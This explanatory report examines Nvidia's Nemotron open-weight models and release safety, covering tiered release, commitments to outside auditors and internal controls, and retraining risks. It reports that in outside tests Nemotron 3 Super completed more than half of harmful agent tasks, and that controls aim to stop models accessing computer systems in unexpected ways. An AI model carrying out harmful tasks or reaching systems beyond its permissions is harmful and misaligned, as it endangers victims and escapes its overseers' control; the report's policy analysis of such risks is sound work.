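*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers release models in tiers rather than all or nothing, with more openness for those they have shown to be safe in a given setting. This would fit Nemotron well, because Nvidia could publish a small model freely and give a very capable one to defenders first. But a public download cannot be undone, so the developer has to judge the model's abilities correctly before allowing one, including any abilities others might add by further training.

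### What does Nvidia do before a release?

Nvidia trains its models to behave safely. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* lists safety among the aims of fine-tuning and says that Nvidia trained a specialist teacher model for alignment, meaning behavior that matches what people intend. Its opening chart compares Super with six other open models on agent tasks, coding, mathematics and science, images, long texts and chat, but not on safety.

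In Drayson's outside tests for Jupiter-N, the earlier model, Nemotron 3 Super, completed more than half of the harmful agent tasks. A model can attempt a crime that it is too weak to carry out, so this result does not show that Nemotron could have done serious damage. But it suggests that Nvidia was relying more on the model's limited ability than on its refusals to prevent harm, and that protection will weaken as Nemotron improves.

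In December, Nvidia made new commitments together with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, gives these dates:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, partly to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways |
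| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The accord behind these dates is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The commitments also suit closed models better than open ones. An auditor can check how OpenAI monitors a model on its own servers, but nobody can monitor the copies of Nemotron that people have downloaded. An auditor would have to examine Nvidia's models before release and have the power to delay it, but none of the four commitments provides for that.

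They also do not require testing how dangerous a model becomes after someone deliberately retrains it, which is the test that matters most for open weights. OpenAI ran a test like this on gpt-oss in 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab held back the weights of Inkling 2 Small while outsiders looked for dangerous behavior. Nvidia could adopt both practices before Nemotron 4 at little cost compared with training the model. Amazon, the maker of Ergo, was not among the six companies.
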